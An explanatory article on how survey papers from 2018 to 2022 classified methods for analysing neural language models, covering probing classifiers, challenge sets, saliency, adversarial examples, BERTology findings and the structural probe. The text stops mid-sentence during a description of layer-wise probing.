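# How surveys from 2018 to 2022 classified methods for analysing neural language models

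## The models under study and the survey papers

A neural language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. Training sets its millions of numerical weights, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them. During the 2010s, such networks became the main method in most of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, from translation to question answering. Researchers then began to study what the networks had learned about language and how they produced their outputs. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups wrote surveys that classified this fast-growing literature on different principles.

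### From recurrent networks to BERT

A network of this kind replaces each word with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the output of the layer below. The representation of a word or sentence at a given layer is the vector that the network computes for it there. A neuron is a single dimension of a representation, or a single unit in a layer.

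Most of the early analysis work dealt with recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a hidden state, a vector that serves as its memory, from each word to the next. At step t it computes the new hidden state from the old one and from the vector of the current word:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Anything the network retains about the start of a sentence must therefore pass through every later state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent type, adds gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. Verwimp and colleagues found that an LSTM language model retains traces of a word for up to 30 steps, and that it retains some classes of word, including pronouns, longer than others. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) describe the experiment in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, their report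 on a 2018 workshop.

Translation systems of the period joined two networks, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to this design in 2014. For each word it writes, the decoder computes a weight for every source word and combines the encoder's states in proportion to those weights. The weights are easy to draw as a grid. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), the earliest of the surveys, reproduces such a grid for an English sentence and its French translation, where the weights for "European Economic Area" follow the changed order of noun and adjective.

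The Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no recurrence at all. Its words exchange information directly through self-attention, in units called heads. For every word i, a head computes three vectors: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It compares the query of word i with the keys of all the words in the sentence, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses these to average the values:

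a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here d is the length of the key vectors, a_ij is the attention weight from word i to word j, and z_i is the head's output for word i.

BERT, a model from Google, is a stack of such layers. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) outlines how each layer combines the outputs of its heads and runs them through a fully connected layer, while a skip connection carries the layer's input past these operations. In the smaller "base" version, each layer's output has 768 neurons per word and each head's output has 64.

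BERT's training has two stages. In pre-training, the network is given text in which some words are masked at random, and it predicts them from the context on both sides. It also predicts whether two sentences stood next to each other. Neither task needs human annotation, since the answers are already in the text. In fine-tuning, developers typically add one or more layers on top and train the network further on a task such as classifying reviews. As a result of this design, a word no longer has one fixed vector, which is important for anyone analysing the model. The "capital" of a country and the "capital" of a bank get different representations, and these change again from layer to layer.

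The models being studied changed quickly. Alishahi and colleagues review submissions from October 2018, two of which examined the Transformer's encoder. Little was then known about why it worked so well. By the end of 2020, Rogers and colleagues could draw on over 150 studies of BERT alone.

### What earlier systems had supplied by hand

Before neural networks, the developer of a language system usually decided which features of a text it would use, such as word endings, parts of speech, syntactic categories or relations of meaning. The system learned how much weight to give each feature, and a researcher could in principle read the weights to see which features mattered. In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020), Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues count rules, decision trees, hidden Markov models and logistic regression among the inherently explainable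 techniques. Belinkov and Glass, however, question how feasible it was to read the weights in practice, for instance with support vector machines that work in very many dimensions.

An end-to-end network gets no list of linguistic concepts. Training on pairs of inputs and outputs, such as English sentences and their French translations, adjusts its weights until it maps one to the other. If the translation depends on whether a noun is plural, the network has to learn to detect that from the pairs, and it has no labelled place to store the result. Researchers therefore began to ask whether a network captures linguistic concepts on its own and, if so, where. This question had hardly come up for the older systems, whose developers knew which concepts they had put in. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight asked of a translation network, "What kind of syntactic information is learned, and how much?"

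Some researchers responded to end-to-end systems by building linguistic knowledge back into the networks. Others tried to understand existing networks, and the surveys mainly cover this second group's work.

Researchers were already analysing neural language models around 1990. Jeffrey Elman trained small recurrent networks on artificial sentences and clustered their hidden states. The words fell into groups that matched lexical categories, although the training data did not label them. Belinkov and Glass note that his methods, which included plotting activations over time, were still in use almost thirty years later.

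### Probes, challenge sets, saliency and interventions

Four instruments recur throughout the literature, and one sentence from *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) can illustrate them: "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA". The paper annotates "receives" as a third-person singular present-tense verb, "Obama" as a person, and "the capital" as a noun phrase.

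A probing classifier, or probe, is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's frozen representations. For example, it might have to predict the label "third-person singular verb" from the vector for "receives" alone. If it does so better than a stated baseline, the property is decodable from that vector. Alishahi and colleagues list "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier" and "decoding" as other names for the technique.

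A challenge set is a test set that isolates particular phenomena, regardless of how often they occur in ordinary text. A challenge set for verb agreement could contain pairs such as "Obama receives Netanyahu" and "Obama receive Netanyahu", and researchers would count how often the model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Each of these is a minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ in a single respect, only one of which is acceptable.

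A saliency score measures how much a part of the input contributed to a prediction. If a classifier labels the example sentence as politics, saliency scores would rank "Obama", "capital" and the other words by how much each contributed to that label. One common way to compute the scores is to take the derivative of the output with respect to each word's vector.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internal state, made to observe the effect on its output. A researcher could alter the hidden state after "Obama" so that a probe classifies it as plural, then check whether the model now gives "receive" a higher probability than "receives". If altering or removing information changes the output, the model counts as using that information, which is a stronger claim than that the information is decodable.

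### The workshop, the tutorials and the surveys

Work with these instruments first got a venue of its own in October 2018, when Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen organised the BlackboxNLP workshop at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. They received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. Four themes dominated:

- changing the input and measuring the effect on performance;
- decoding interpretable knowledge from internal representations;
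- redesigning networks so that they are easier to explain;
- testing networks on simplified or formal languages.

Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award for a paper that used a probe to guide an intervention on a language model's hidden states. A second workshop followed in 2019, and by 2020 the main conferences had a regular track for analysis and interpretability.

Two tutorials in 2020 introduced newcomers to the field. On 5 July, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020) taught *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*. They separated structural analysis, which uses probes to examine the network's internals, from behavioural studies, which rely on challenge sets. In November, at EMNLP, Wallace, Gardner and Singh (2020) taught *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models* and presented code that produces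 and displays such interpretations. The two tutorials reflect a division also found in the surveys, between research on what a model has learned in general and research on why it gave a particular answer.

Three surveys from 2021 belong mainly to the research on explanation. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) covers only post-hoc methods, defined as those that provide an explanation after a model has been trained. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) includes methods that trace a prediction back to examples in the training data. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) covers only local methods, which explain one prediction at a time, whereas global methods explain the model's predictive process as a whole. In the research on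 analysis, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the weaknesses of probing, the most common of the methods Belinkov had earlier surveyed with Glass.

| Survey | Date | Works covered and how chosen | Basis of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass | Preprint December 2018, journal 2019 | As much current work as possible, with references in online tables | Research question and method |
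| Rogers and colleagues | 2020 | Over 150 studies of BERT | Kind of knowledge found and its place in the model |
| Danilevsky and colleagues | 2020 | 50 papers, out of 107 found by title keywords at four conferences, 2013–2019 | Type of explanation |
| Belinkov | Preprint 2021, journal 2022 | Studies that use, criticise or improve probes | Parts of a probing experiment |
| Sajjad and colleagues | 2021 | Work on individual neurons | Method of analysing neurons |
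| Madsen and colleagues | 2021 | Post-hoc methods for neural networks | How an explanation is communicated and what information it needs |
| Sun and colleagues | 2021 | Interpretation methods for neural NLP models | Whether the explanation points to training examples, the test input or both |
| Luo and colleagues | 2021 | Local methods, without counterfactual and example-based ones | Input features, explanations in words, or probing |

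The table is not exhaustive. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), for example, divides the methods into causal and non-causal ones.

Three of the surveys also share an author, Belinkov, who co-wrote the first, helped teach the ACL tutorial, and then wrote the review of probing. The tutorial drew mostly on the first survey. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

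Any figure a survey reports depends on how its papers were selected. Danilevsky and colleagues searched the proceedings of ACL, NAACL, EMNLP and COLING for titles with words such as "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparent", and found 107 papers. At least two reviewers read each one, and they excluded 57 that did not treat explainability as a way to understand how a model arrives at its result, leaving 50. They concede that a title search may miss related work, but expect a paper with explainability as a major component to have such a word in its title. That is a reasonable assumption for research on explanations, but it works badly for probing. For example, a much-cited 2018 paper by Conneau and colleagues has a title about probing sentence embeddings for linguistic properties, which contains none of the three words. Percentages calculated from the 50 papers therefore describe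 work presented as explanation and can't be generalised to all analysis of language models.

The surveys also serve different readers. Danilevsky and colleagues focus on end users who want to know how a model arrived at a result, and they leave out explanations of a model's general behaviour. Rogers and colleagues look for knowledge that would help researchers improve BERT's architecture. Madsen and colleagues consider accountability perhaps the core motivation, because someone may have to explain a harmful mistake.

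Surveys that use the same terms can still classify a method differently. Luo and colleagues include probing among local methods, while both Madsen and colleagues and Sajjad and colleagues include it among global ones.

Some of the differences are substantive. Researchers can disagree about whether the right unit of analysis is the whole representation, the single neuron or the single prediction, and about whether a model uses the information that a probe can decode from it. They can also question whether parts of speech and syntax trees, which linguists devised to describe human language, are the right things to look for in a network that learned its own way of predicting words. Nobody has an independent record of what happens inside such a network, so each survey has to address in its own way how to show that an analysis is correct.

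## Sorting studies by research question and method

Belinkov and Glass sorted the literature of 2018 into six themes, based on the research trends they saw in it. The first covers studies of the linguistic information that a network captures. The others are visualization, challenge sets, adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly so that the model gives a different, wrong output), explanations of predictions, and a small group of methods that fit none of these.

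For three of its themes, the survey also sets criteria for classifying each study. The resulting tables are on its companion site, *Analysis Methods in Neural NLP* (2019), where anyone can propose additions.

| Theme | Criteria for filing a study |
|---|---|
| Linguistic information | Network component, linguistic property, analysis method |
| Challenge sets | Task, linguistic phenomena, languages, size, construction method |
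| Adversarial examples | Attacker's knowledge, specificity of the attack, linguistic unit changed, task attacked |

The remaining themes have no such table, and Belinkov and Glass discuss them in running prose only.

### Forerunners from 1986 to 1991

Several of these themes appeared long before deep learning became popular. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland built a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once and keeps no memory, to learn the English past tense. They wanted to model how children acquire past forms, so they were especially interested in how its performance changed during training. They also built a version with only eight input and eight output units, small enough for them to describe the whole network and examine how its weights reflected particular rules.

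Jeffrey Elman's papers of 1989 to 1991 come closer to current practice. He clustered hidden states into lexical categories, and he also trained a network to predict text character by character and showed that it learned the notion of a word. His networks also learned number agreement. To see how, he projected their hidden states onto dimensions that he found to capture properties such as whether a sentence was singular or plural, or how many arguments a verb takes. Elman recognised that he had done little to evaluate generalization, but other researchers applied similar analyses to other networks and tasks from 1990 onwards.

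### Filing a study by method, phenomenon and component

Belinkov and Glass use the 2016 study by Shi, Padhi and Knight as a worked example of their first theme. Shi and colleagues trained two networks on ordinary parallel text, one to translate English into French and the other to translate English into German. They then froze the weights, ran both encoders on English sentences with syntactic annotations, and recorded the hidden states for each sentence.

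Shi and colleagues fed these hidden states to a probe, in this case a logistic regression classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities. For single words, the probe predicted the part of speech and the smallest phrase containing the word. For whole sentences, it predicted the tense, the voice and the sequence of phrases at the top of the syntax tree. The encoder was frozen and had never seen these labels, so the researchers took the probe's accuracy as a measure of how much syntax the encoder had learned from translating.

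The researchers concluded that the encoders learn a significant amount of syntax about both words and sentences. When they compared the layers, they found that the lower layer preserved local features better, while the upper layer tended to contain more global and abstract information.

In the scheme, the study's method is classification, its phenomenon is syntax and its component is the hidden states of a recurrent encoder. Classification is the most common method in the theme, but some studies used others. Voita and colleagues (2018) counted how often a translation network's attention weights agreed with anaphora, the link between a pronoun and the noun it refers to. Qian and colleagues (2016) computed correlations between a recurrent network's activations and a word's depth in the syntax tree. Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) studied a network that had learned to relate speech to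 images. They took three speech sounds, A, B and X, and checked whether the network's representation of X was closer to that of A or that of B. From the results for each layer, they concluded that lower layers generally encode more phonology.

| Study | Method | Phenomenon | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Classification | Syntax of words and sentences | Hidden states of a translation encoder |
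| Voita and colleagues | Agreement count | Anaphora | Attention weights |
| Qian and colleagues | Correlation | Depth in the syntax tree | Hidden states of a recurrent network |
| Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała | Discrimination test | Speech sounds | Layers of a speech-and-image network |

All four methods establish a correlation between a component and a property, which does not yet show that the network uses the information.

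Sorting studies this way reveals gaps in the research. Belinkov and Glass saw, for example, that few researchers had analysed convolutional networks for language, which process a text through a sliding window of neighbouring words. They could also compare results across studies. Networks appeared to learn frequent properties well and some rare ones poorly. Linzen and colleagues (2016) had found that LSTM language models get subject-verb agreement right in many common cases, but need direct training on agreement for the harder ones. Differences between layers like those Shi and colleagues found had also appeared in several other recurrent networks.

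The three dimensions describe how researchers set up a study, but not what they found. For example, the description "hidden states of a translation encoder" omits the difference between the lower and upper layers, which is the most interesting result of the 2016 study. The dimensions also omit the systems used for comparison, which were important in a follow-up, *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020). The follow-up compared translation encoders across target languages, and also with recurrent networks trained directly on syntax and a parser based on a probabilistic grammar, which assigns a probability to each grammatical rule. The parser was less accurate overall, but it often did well on the sentences that the recurrent networks got wrong. This suggests that a recurrent architecture limits the kinds of syntax a network can learn, which researchers could not have inferred from the encoders alone.

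### Visualization

The simplest visualization colours each word or character of a text according to the activation of one neuron. Belinkov and Glass reproduce such a heatmap, in which blue marks negative values and red marks positive ones, for a neuron whose activation follows a word's position in the sentence. A reader can see the neuron's apparent function within seconds.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, used the technique on networks that predict the next character of a text. They trained recurrent networks of several types on Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters long, and on 6.2 million characters of source code from the Linux kernel. For the heatmaps they looked inside the LSTMs, where each memory cell is updated at every character:

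c_t = f ⊙ c_{t−1} + i ⊙ g

h_t = o ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here c_t is the vector of memory cells, h_t is the hidden state, g is the new content and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The gates f, i and o contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory is kept, how much new content is added, and how much of the memory is passed to the hidden state. The colours in the heatmaps show tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1.

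One cell acted like a counter for line length, starting high and decaying with every character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the parentheses after an "if". One became more active as the code's indentation increased. During training, the error signal could reach back only 100 characters, yet the cell for quotation marks tracked a quotation for about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalize to longer ones.

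A heatmap of a chosen cell shows that such a cell exists, but not how typical it is. Karpathy and colleagues therefore also computed the fraction of time that every gate spent above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates (the f in the formula) were almost always above 0.9, which means that their cells keep their contents for very long periods. No cell had a forget gate that stayed below 0.1, so none worked without memory. Gates in the first layer spent much less time in either range, and Karpathy and colleagues said they struggled to explain why.

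They also compared the networks with a model that predicts each character from statistics about the previous 20 characters. On *War and Peace*, their best recurrent network had a cross-entropy of 1.077, compared with 1.195 for this model (lower is better). On the Linux code, the figures were 0.84 and 0.889. The LSTM's advantage was greatest on special characters that depend on distant context, such as closing brackets. This is stronger evidence of long memory than the pictures because it comes from a test set of about 300,000 characters rather than a few selected cells.

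Bahdanau and colleagues drew the attention weights of a translation network as a grid. Others later drew similar grids for summarization, word inflection and matching users on social media.

Unlike attention weights, which the network computes anyway, saliency scores require an extra computation. Ghaeini and colleagues (2018) calculated them for intermediate values inside the network instead of the input words. Like many visualization methods, saliency came from computer vision, where it highlights the important regions of an image. In a text, it highlights words, and authors typically show the results for a few selected examples.

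In clustering studies, researchers group activations by similarity and compare the groups with a linguistic property, as Elman had done. This does not require a prediction to explain. Brunner and colleagues (2017) clustered sentence representations from an encoder trained on several tasks at once. Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała clustered the representations of speech sounds in their speech-and-image network.

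By 2018 researchers could also use online tools instead of programming every visualization themselves. LSTMVis (2016), by Strobelt and colleagues, traces how hidden states change as a recurrent network reads. The same group's Seq2Seq-Vis displays the parts of a sequence-to-sequence network and lets the user test alternative decisions. A tool by Rikters (2018) compares attention alignments and uses them to compute a confidence score for the translation, while NeuroX finds and analyses single neurons. Belinkov and Glass hoped that researchers would make such tools part of their regular work. They were unsure how useful the visualizations would be, since few authors had evaluated theirs beyond showing examples.

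### Adversarial examples

Understanding a model, Belinkov and Glass argue, includes understanding its failures. They adopt the usual definition from machine learning. Let f be the model, x an input and l the label that f gives to x. The task is to find an input x′ as close to x as possible that receives a different label l′:

min over x′ of ‖x − x′‖, subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′ and l ≠ l′

The expression ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The definition works well for images. An image is a list of pixel values, so the distance is easy to measure, and an algorithm can follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels affects the output most. The altered image can look identical to the original to a person.

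The definition of an adversarial example is hard to apply to text for two reasons. First, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences. Replacing "good" with either "bad" or "fine" changes one word, but only "bad" reverses the meaning. Second, words are discrete, so if an algorithm follows a gradient and changes a word's vector slightly, the new vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. Much of the research therefore consists of ways around these problems, and Belinkov and Glass classify it by four criteria.

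- The attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's parameters; in a black-box attack, only to its outputs. White-box attacks usually depend on gradients and are hard to adapt to text, so many researchers turned to black-box ones, often modelled on typing errors that people make anyway.
- The specificity of the attack. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label l′, while a non-targeted attack succeeds with any label other than l. Most attacks on language models were non-targeted, perhaps because a targeted attack typically requires knowledge of the parameters.
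- The linguistic unit. Most researchers changed characters or words. A few added whole sentences or rewrote the input as a paraphrase.
- The task. Text classification, reading comprehension and translation predominate. Attacks on lower-level tasks such as spelling correction were rare.

For example, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) tested translation networks on misspelled text. Using natural errors requires no access to the model and is not meant to produce a particular wrong translation, so that part of the study counts as a black-box, non-targeted, character-level attack on a translation task.

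None of the four criteria measures the size of the change, which the definition requires to be minimal, and Belinkov and Glass discuss size separately. Some researchers limited the number of edits, and others accepted only replacements close in meaning to the original word. Some checked whether people could still classify the changed text correctly, but this does not show whether people notice the change. Belinkov and Glass consider it more informative to have people judge how grammatical the new text is and how similar it is to the original, and they ask for more such studies.

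Research on robustness has continued with much larger models. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) concluded that many long-standing robustness problems remained unresolved and that reported success rates of adversarial attacks were exaggerated. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) cites evidence that changing one character of a question can significantly affect a large language model's accuracy. Attacks are still commonly sorted by the linguistic unit they change. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) sorts them by character, word and sentence, and found that models that write code coped moderately well with changed characters but were most vulnerable to changed words.

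However, comparisons between units depend heavily on the measure. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of change to the same texts and measured the effects on the output, the hidden states and individual attention heads. When they replaced 30% of the tokens (the units into which a model divides text) at random, GPT-2's output diverged from the original by 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing 30% of the words had almost the same effect, 0.569. But the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable the model finds the text, rose from 3.9 to 8.6 when tokens were replaced and only to 7.4 when words were replaced. Chan and colleagues warn that a claim of robustness based on a single measure can mislead.

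Random changes to characters made the output diverge most, by 0.544 at a rate of 5%, against 0.179 for tokens at the same rate. But at a 5% chance of replacement per character, a five-letter word has about a 23% chance of containing an error. The text therefore changes much more than the rate suggests, so the result doesn't show that characters are the weakest point. The lack of a measure of distance still makes it hard to compare different kinds of change.

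Chan and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters, so their figures can't be applied to the leading models of 2026. The purpose of such experiments has changed. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) contrasts earlier work, which designed attacks for particular applications, with its own use of changed characters as a controlled way to study how models process text. Belinkov and Glass gave a similar reason for including adversarial examples in a survey of analysis methods.

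### Explanations and the remaining methods

Belinkov and Glass found relatively little work on explaining single predictions. One approach trains the model to produce an explanation along with its answer, but people must first write explanations for it to learn from. Another uses part of the input as the explanation. Lei and colleagues (2016), for instance, trained a network to select the fragments of a review that justify its rating. Such fragments show which words mattered but reveal little about the computations between the input and the prediction.

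The mixed group of other methods includes a study by Li and colleagues (2016), who erased single dimensions of a word vector or hidden state and measured how the label probabilities changed. In some word vectors, a few dimensions carried much of the information, but it was spread more widely in the hidden layers. They also erased whole words to find which ones determined a sentiment classifier's output.

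In a word-intrusion test, researchers pick several words that score high on one dimension of the word vectors, add a word that does not, and ask human subjects to find the intruder. If the subjects succeed, the dimension probably corresponds to something people can recognise. These tests take a lot of human work when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so some researchers have looked for automatic substitutes.

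A third line of work trains networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One example is the set of strings in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. To recognise it, a network has to count. Because researchers know the rules, they can determine which kinds of structure an architecture can learn. Das and colleagues did this as early as 1992.

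Surprisingly, the survey places erasure among its miscellaneous methods, even though erasing part of a hidden state is an intervention and can therefore show what the network uses. This placement reflects how few researchers worked this way in 2018 and is little indication of the method's value.

### Themes that overlap

The six themes follow no single principle. Linguistic information is a research question, visualization is a way of presenting results, a challenge set is a dataset, and explaining predictions is a goal. A study can therefore belong under several headings. Belinkov and Glass cite the agreement study by Linzen and colleagues once for its finding about LSTMs and again for its test set of more than a million examples. They cite Qian and colleagues, and the study of speech sounds by Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, under both linguistic information and visualization.

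Grouping studies by theme makes it harder to answer a specific question, such as how recurrent networks handle subject-verb agreement. Elman's plots of hidden units are under visualization, the results of Linzen and colleagues are under linguistic information, and the agreement tests that Gulordava and colleagues (2018) built for English, Russian, Hebrew and Italian are under challenge sets. The intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues, which improved a network's agreement predictions, comes up in a discussion of what probes cannot show. The reader has to collect these studies and decide how they fit together. The reader also can't find out how much attention each question received by counting the studies under each theme.

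There is still a good case for sorting studies loosely. A researcher building a test set would read Linzen and colleagues to learn how they extracted their examples, while a linguist would read them to learn what the networks learned. A scheme with one place per study would hide one of these two contributions. The themes also do not depend on a particular type of network. Most of the studies in the survey deal with recurrent networks, but researchers could probe a Transformer, visualize it or test it on a challenge set as soon as it appeared. In the themes with tables, where they needed precision, Belinkov and Glass used criteria that apply to every study in the theme.

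A Stanford course handout divides the analysis of language models into adversarial testing, adversarial training, probing and feature attribution (another name for saliency and related methods). This list also mixes purposes, because adversarial training is a way to improve a model, whereas the other three are ways to examine one. That is probably not a big problem for a newcomer who wants to know what researchers do, but it is more serious for a reader who wants to judge whether the evidence on a question is complete.

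### Five gaps

At the end of the survey, Belinkov and Glass list what they found missing:

1. Probing had become standard practice without a theoretical foundation, and researchers had not examined closely enough how the probe's task relates to the task the network was trained for.
2. Evaluation of the analyses themselves was often limited or purely qualitative, especially for visualizations.
3. Apart from visualizations, there was little work on explaining predictions, despite growing public demand for explanations of algorithmic decisions.
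4. Most of the work dealt with English, translation being the main exception.
5. There were too few challenge sets for tasks other than translation and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

The first item conflicts with an earlier passage. In the section on probing, Belinkov and Glass write that "better theoretical or empirical foundations are in place", in both the preprint and the published version. They had just remarked that researchers usually take the approach for granted, so they almost certainly meant that such foundations were needed.

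The list omits two problems that the survey discusses. The first is how to measure changes to a text, for which Belinkov and Glass had asked for more human studies. The second is causation, since they had noted that most of the work on linguistic information only measures correlation and had suggested using methods from causal inference. The list comes closest to this second problem in its remark about the probe's task.

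## Sorting findings by what the model knows

Rogers and colleagues sort results by the kind of knowledge they concern, unlike Belinkov and Glass, who sort methods. Under "syntactic knowledge" they discuss probing studies, studies of attention weights, and tests in which the model fills in a missing word, so the reader can see whether the results agree.

| Part of the primer | Question | Subdivisions |
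|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What information does BERT contain? | Syntactic, semantic and world knowledge |
| Localization | Where in the network is it? | Embeddings (the output vectors of the layers), attention heads, layers |
| Training | Which design choices make a difference? | Architecture, training regime, pre-training, fine-tuning |
| Size | How much of the network does BERT need? | Redundancy, compression, pruning |

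The arrangement works because the studies examine one model, BERT. Its trained weights are public, so layer 8 of BERT-base is nearly the same in every study, apart from differences between the versions with and without capital letters. If two studies of BERT disagree, the reason is probably in their methods, whereas earlier disagreements about recurrent networks could also have come from the networks, which often differed between studies. The results are also useful to engineers, who can learn which layers to build on and which parts they might remove.

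The disadvantage is that a finding such as "BERT encodes semantic roles" leaves out the dataset, probe and baseline behind it, so readers who want to judge the finding have to go back to the original study.

### Syntactic, semantic and world knowledge

Rogers and colleagues conclude that BERT's representations contain something like a syntax tree as well as word order. Part of the evidence comes from *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020), which tests BERT on four areas of English grammar. BERT generalised according to sentence structure in three of them: moving an auxiliary verb to form a question, linking reflexive pronouns such as "herself" to the right noun, and detecting the tense of verbs in embedded clauses. In the fourth, the contexts that allow words such as "ever", it generalised according to word order.

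Other results suggest the opposite. In Ettinger's diagnostic tests, BERT's predictions stayed the same even when the words of a sentence were shuffled. Either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete, or it doesn't need syntax for its tasks. Rogers and colleagues favour the second explanation because Glavaš and Vulić found that extra training on parsing made little difference to performance on other tasks. But extra training would also make little difference if BERT already had all the syntax it needed and used it, so this experiment doesn't settle the question.

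For semantics, probes can identify entity types, relations and semantic roles (who did what to whom) from BERT's representations. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that replacing the names in a coreference task, where the model has to find expressions that refer to the same thing, changed 85% of BERT's predictions. Rogers and colleagues infer that BERT has not formed a general concept of a named entity, although probes for named entities score well.

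Researchers mostly test world knowledge by having the model fill in blanks, as in "Cats like to chase ___". Petroni and colleagues found BERT competitive with methods that rely on a knowledge base for some types of relation. But BERT is poor at combining facts. Forbes and colleagues found that it could supply the facts that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer that houses are bigger than people. Some of BERT's correct answers come from stereotypes. For example, it tends to predict that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian, even when this is wrong.

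### The structural probe

Most probes predict one label at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked instead whether a sentence's vectors contain its entire dependency tree, which connects every word to the word it depends on.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's own introduction to the method, explains it with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is the one without food. In the sentence's syntax tree, "chef" is one step from "was", while "store" is four steps away. Anyone who knows the number of steps between every pair of words can redraw the tree by connecting the pairs that are one step apart.

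The probe looks for these distances in the vectors. Since the vectors also contain much that has nothing to do with syntax, the probe first multiplies them by a matrix B and then computes the squared distance:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Here h_i and h_j are the representations of words i and j at one layer. The matrix B is all that the probe learns. Training on sentences with annotated trees adjusts B to bring the squared distances as close as possible to the numbers of steps in the trees:

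min over B of Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

In this expression, d_T is the number of steps in the tree and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² compensates for the larger number of word pairs in long sentences. The squared distance should be 1 for "chef" and "was" and 4 for "store" and "was".

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on new sentences. They connected the words of each sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance, then counted how many connections matched the annotated tree. They compared BERT with ELMo, an earlier pre-trained model built from LSTMs, and with several baselines.

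| Representation | Correct connections |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% |
| Every word simply connected to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors after an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained LSTM layer is the most informative baseline because it has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer, so the difference of about 17 points between them comes from ELMo's training. A second matrix predicts each word's depth in the tree, which shows which of two connected words is the head. At layer 16 of BERT-large, it correctly identified the root of the sentence in 90.1% of cases.

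Hewitt and Manning also restricted the size of B. Results stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024. The distances in the tree are thus encoded in only a small part of the vector space.

The structural probe's designers deliberately chose a strict hypothesis and expected a more complex probe to recover more of the trees. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) reports that even an equally small parser placed more connections correctly in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 percentage points in English. The structural probe's percentage of correct connections is thus better read as a lower limit on how much of the tree is decodable. The probe did better than the parser on the correlation between predicted and true distances. Its squared distances are designed to show whether two words are connected, but not the type and direction of the connection.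 *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) tries to overcome this limitation.

These findings depend on trees that linguists have annotated. Rogers and colleagues point out that every such probe adds some knowledge of its own. They contrast these probes with a parameter-free method by Wu and colleagues, which found syntactic structure not very similar to the annotated trees.

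### Layers and the classical pipeline

Before neural networks, language systems often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged the parts of speech, another used the tags to parse the sentence, and later ones identified semantic roles and coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

Probes for eight tasks were trained on vectors from BERT, whose weights were frozen. Each probe received only the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicted a label, such as the semantic role that connects them. It had no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information it used about the context had to come from those vectors.

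Tenney and colleagues located the information in two ways. In the first, the probe receives a weighted sum of all the layers and learns the weights s_ℓ, which add up to one:

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ)

The factor γ scales the whole sum. The average layer, Σ_ℓ ℓ · s_ℓ, shows where the probe finds the most useful information. In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured how much each new layer improved the score:

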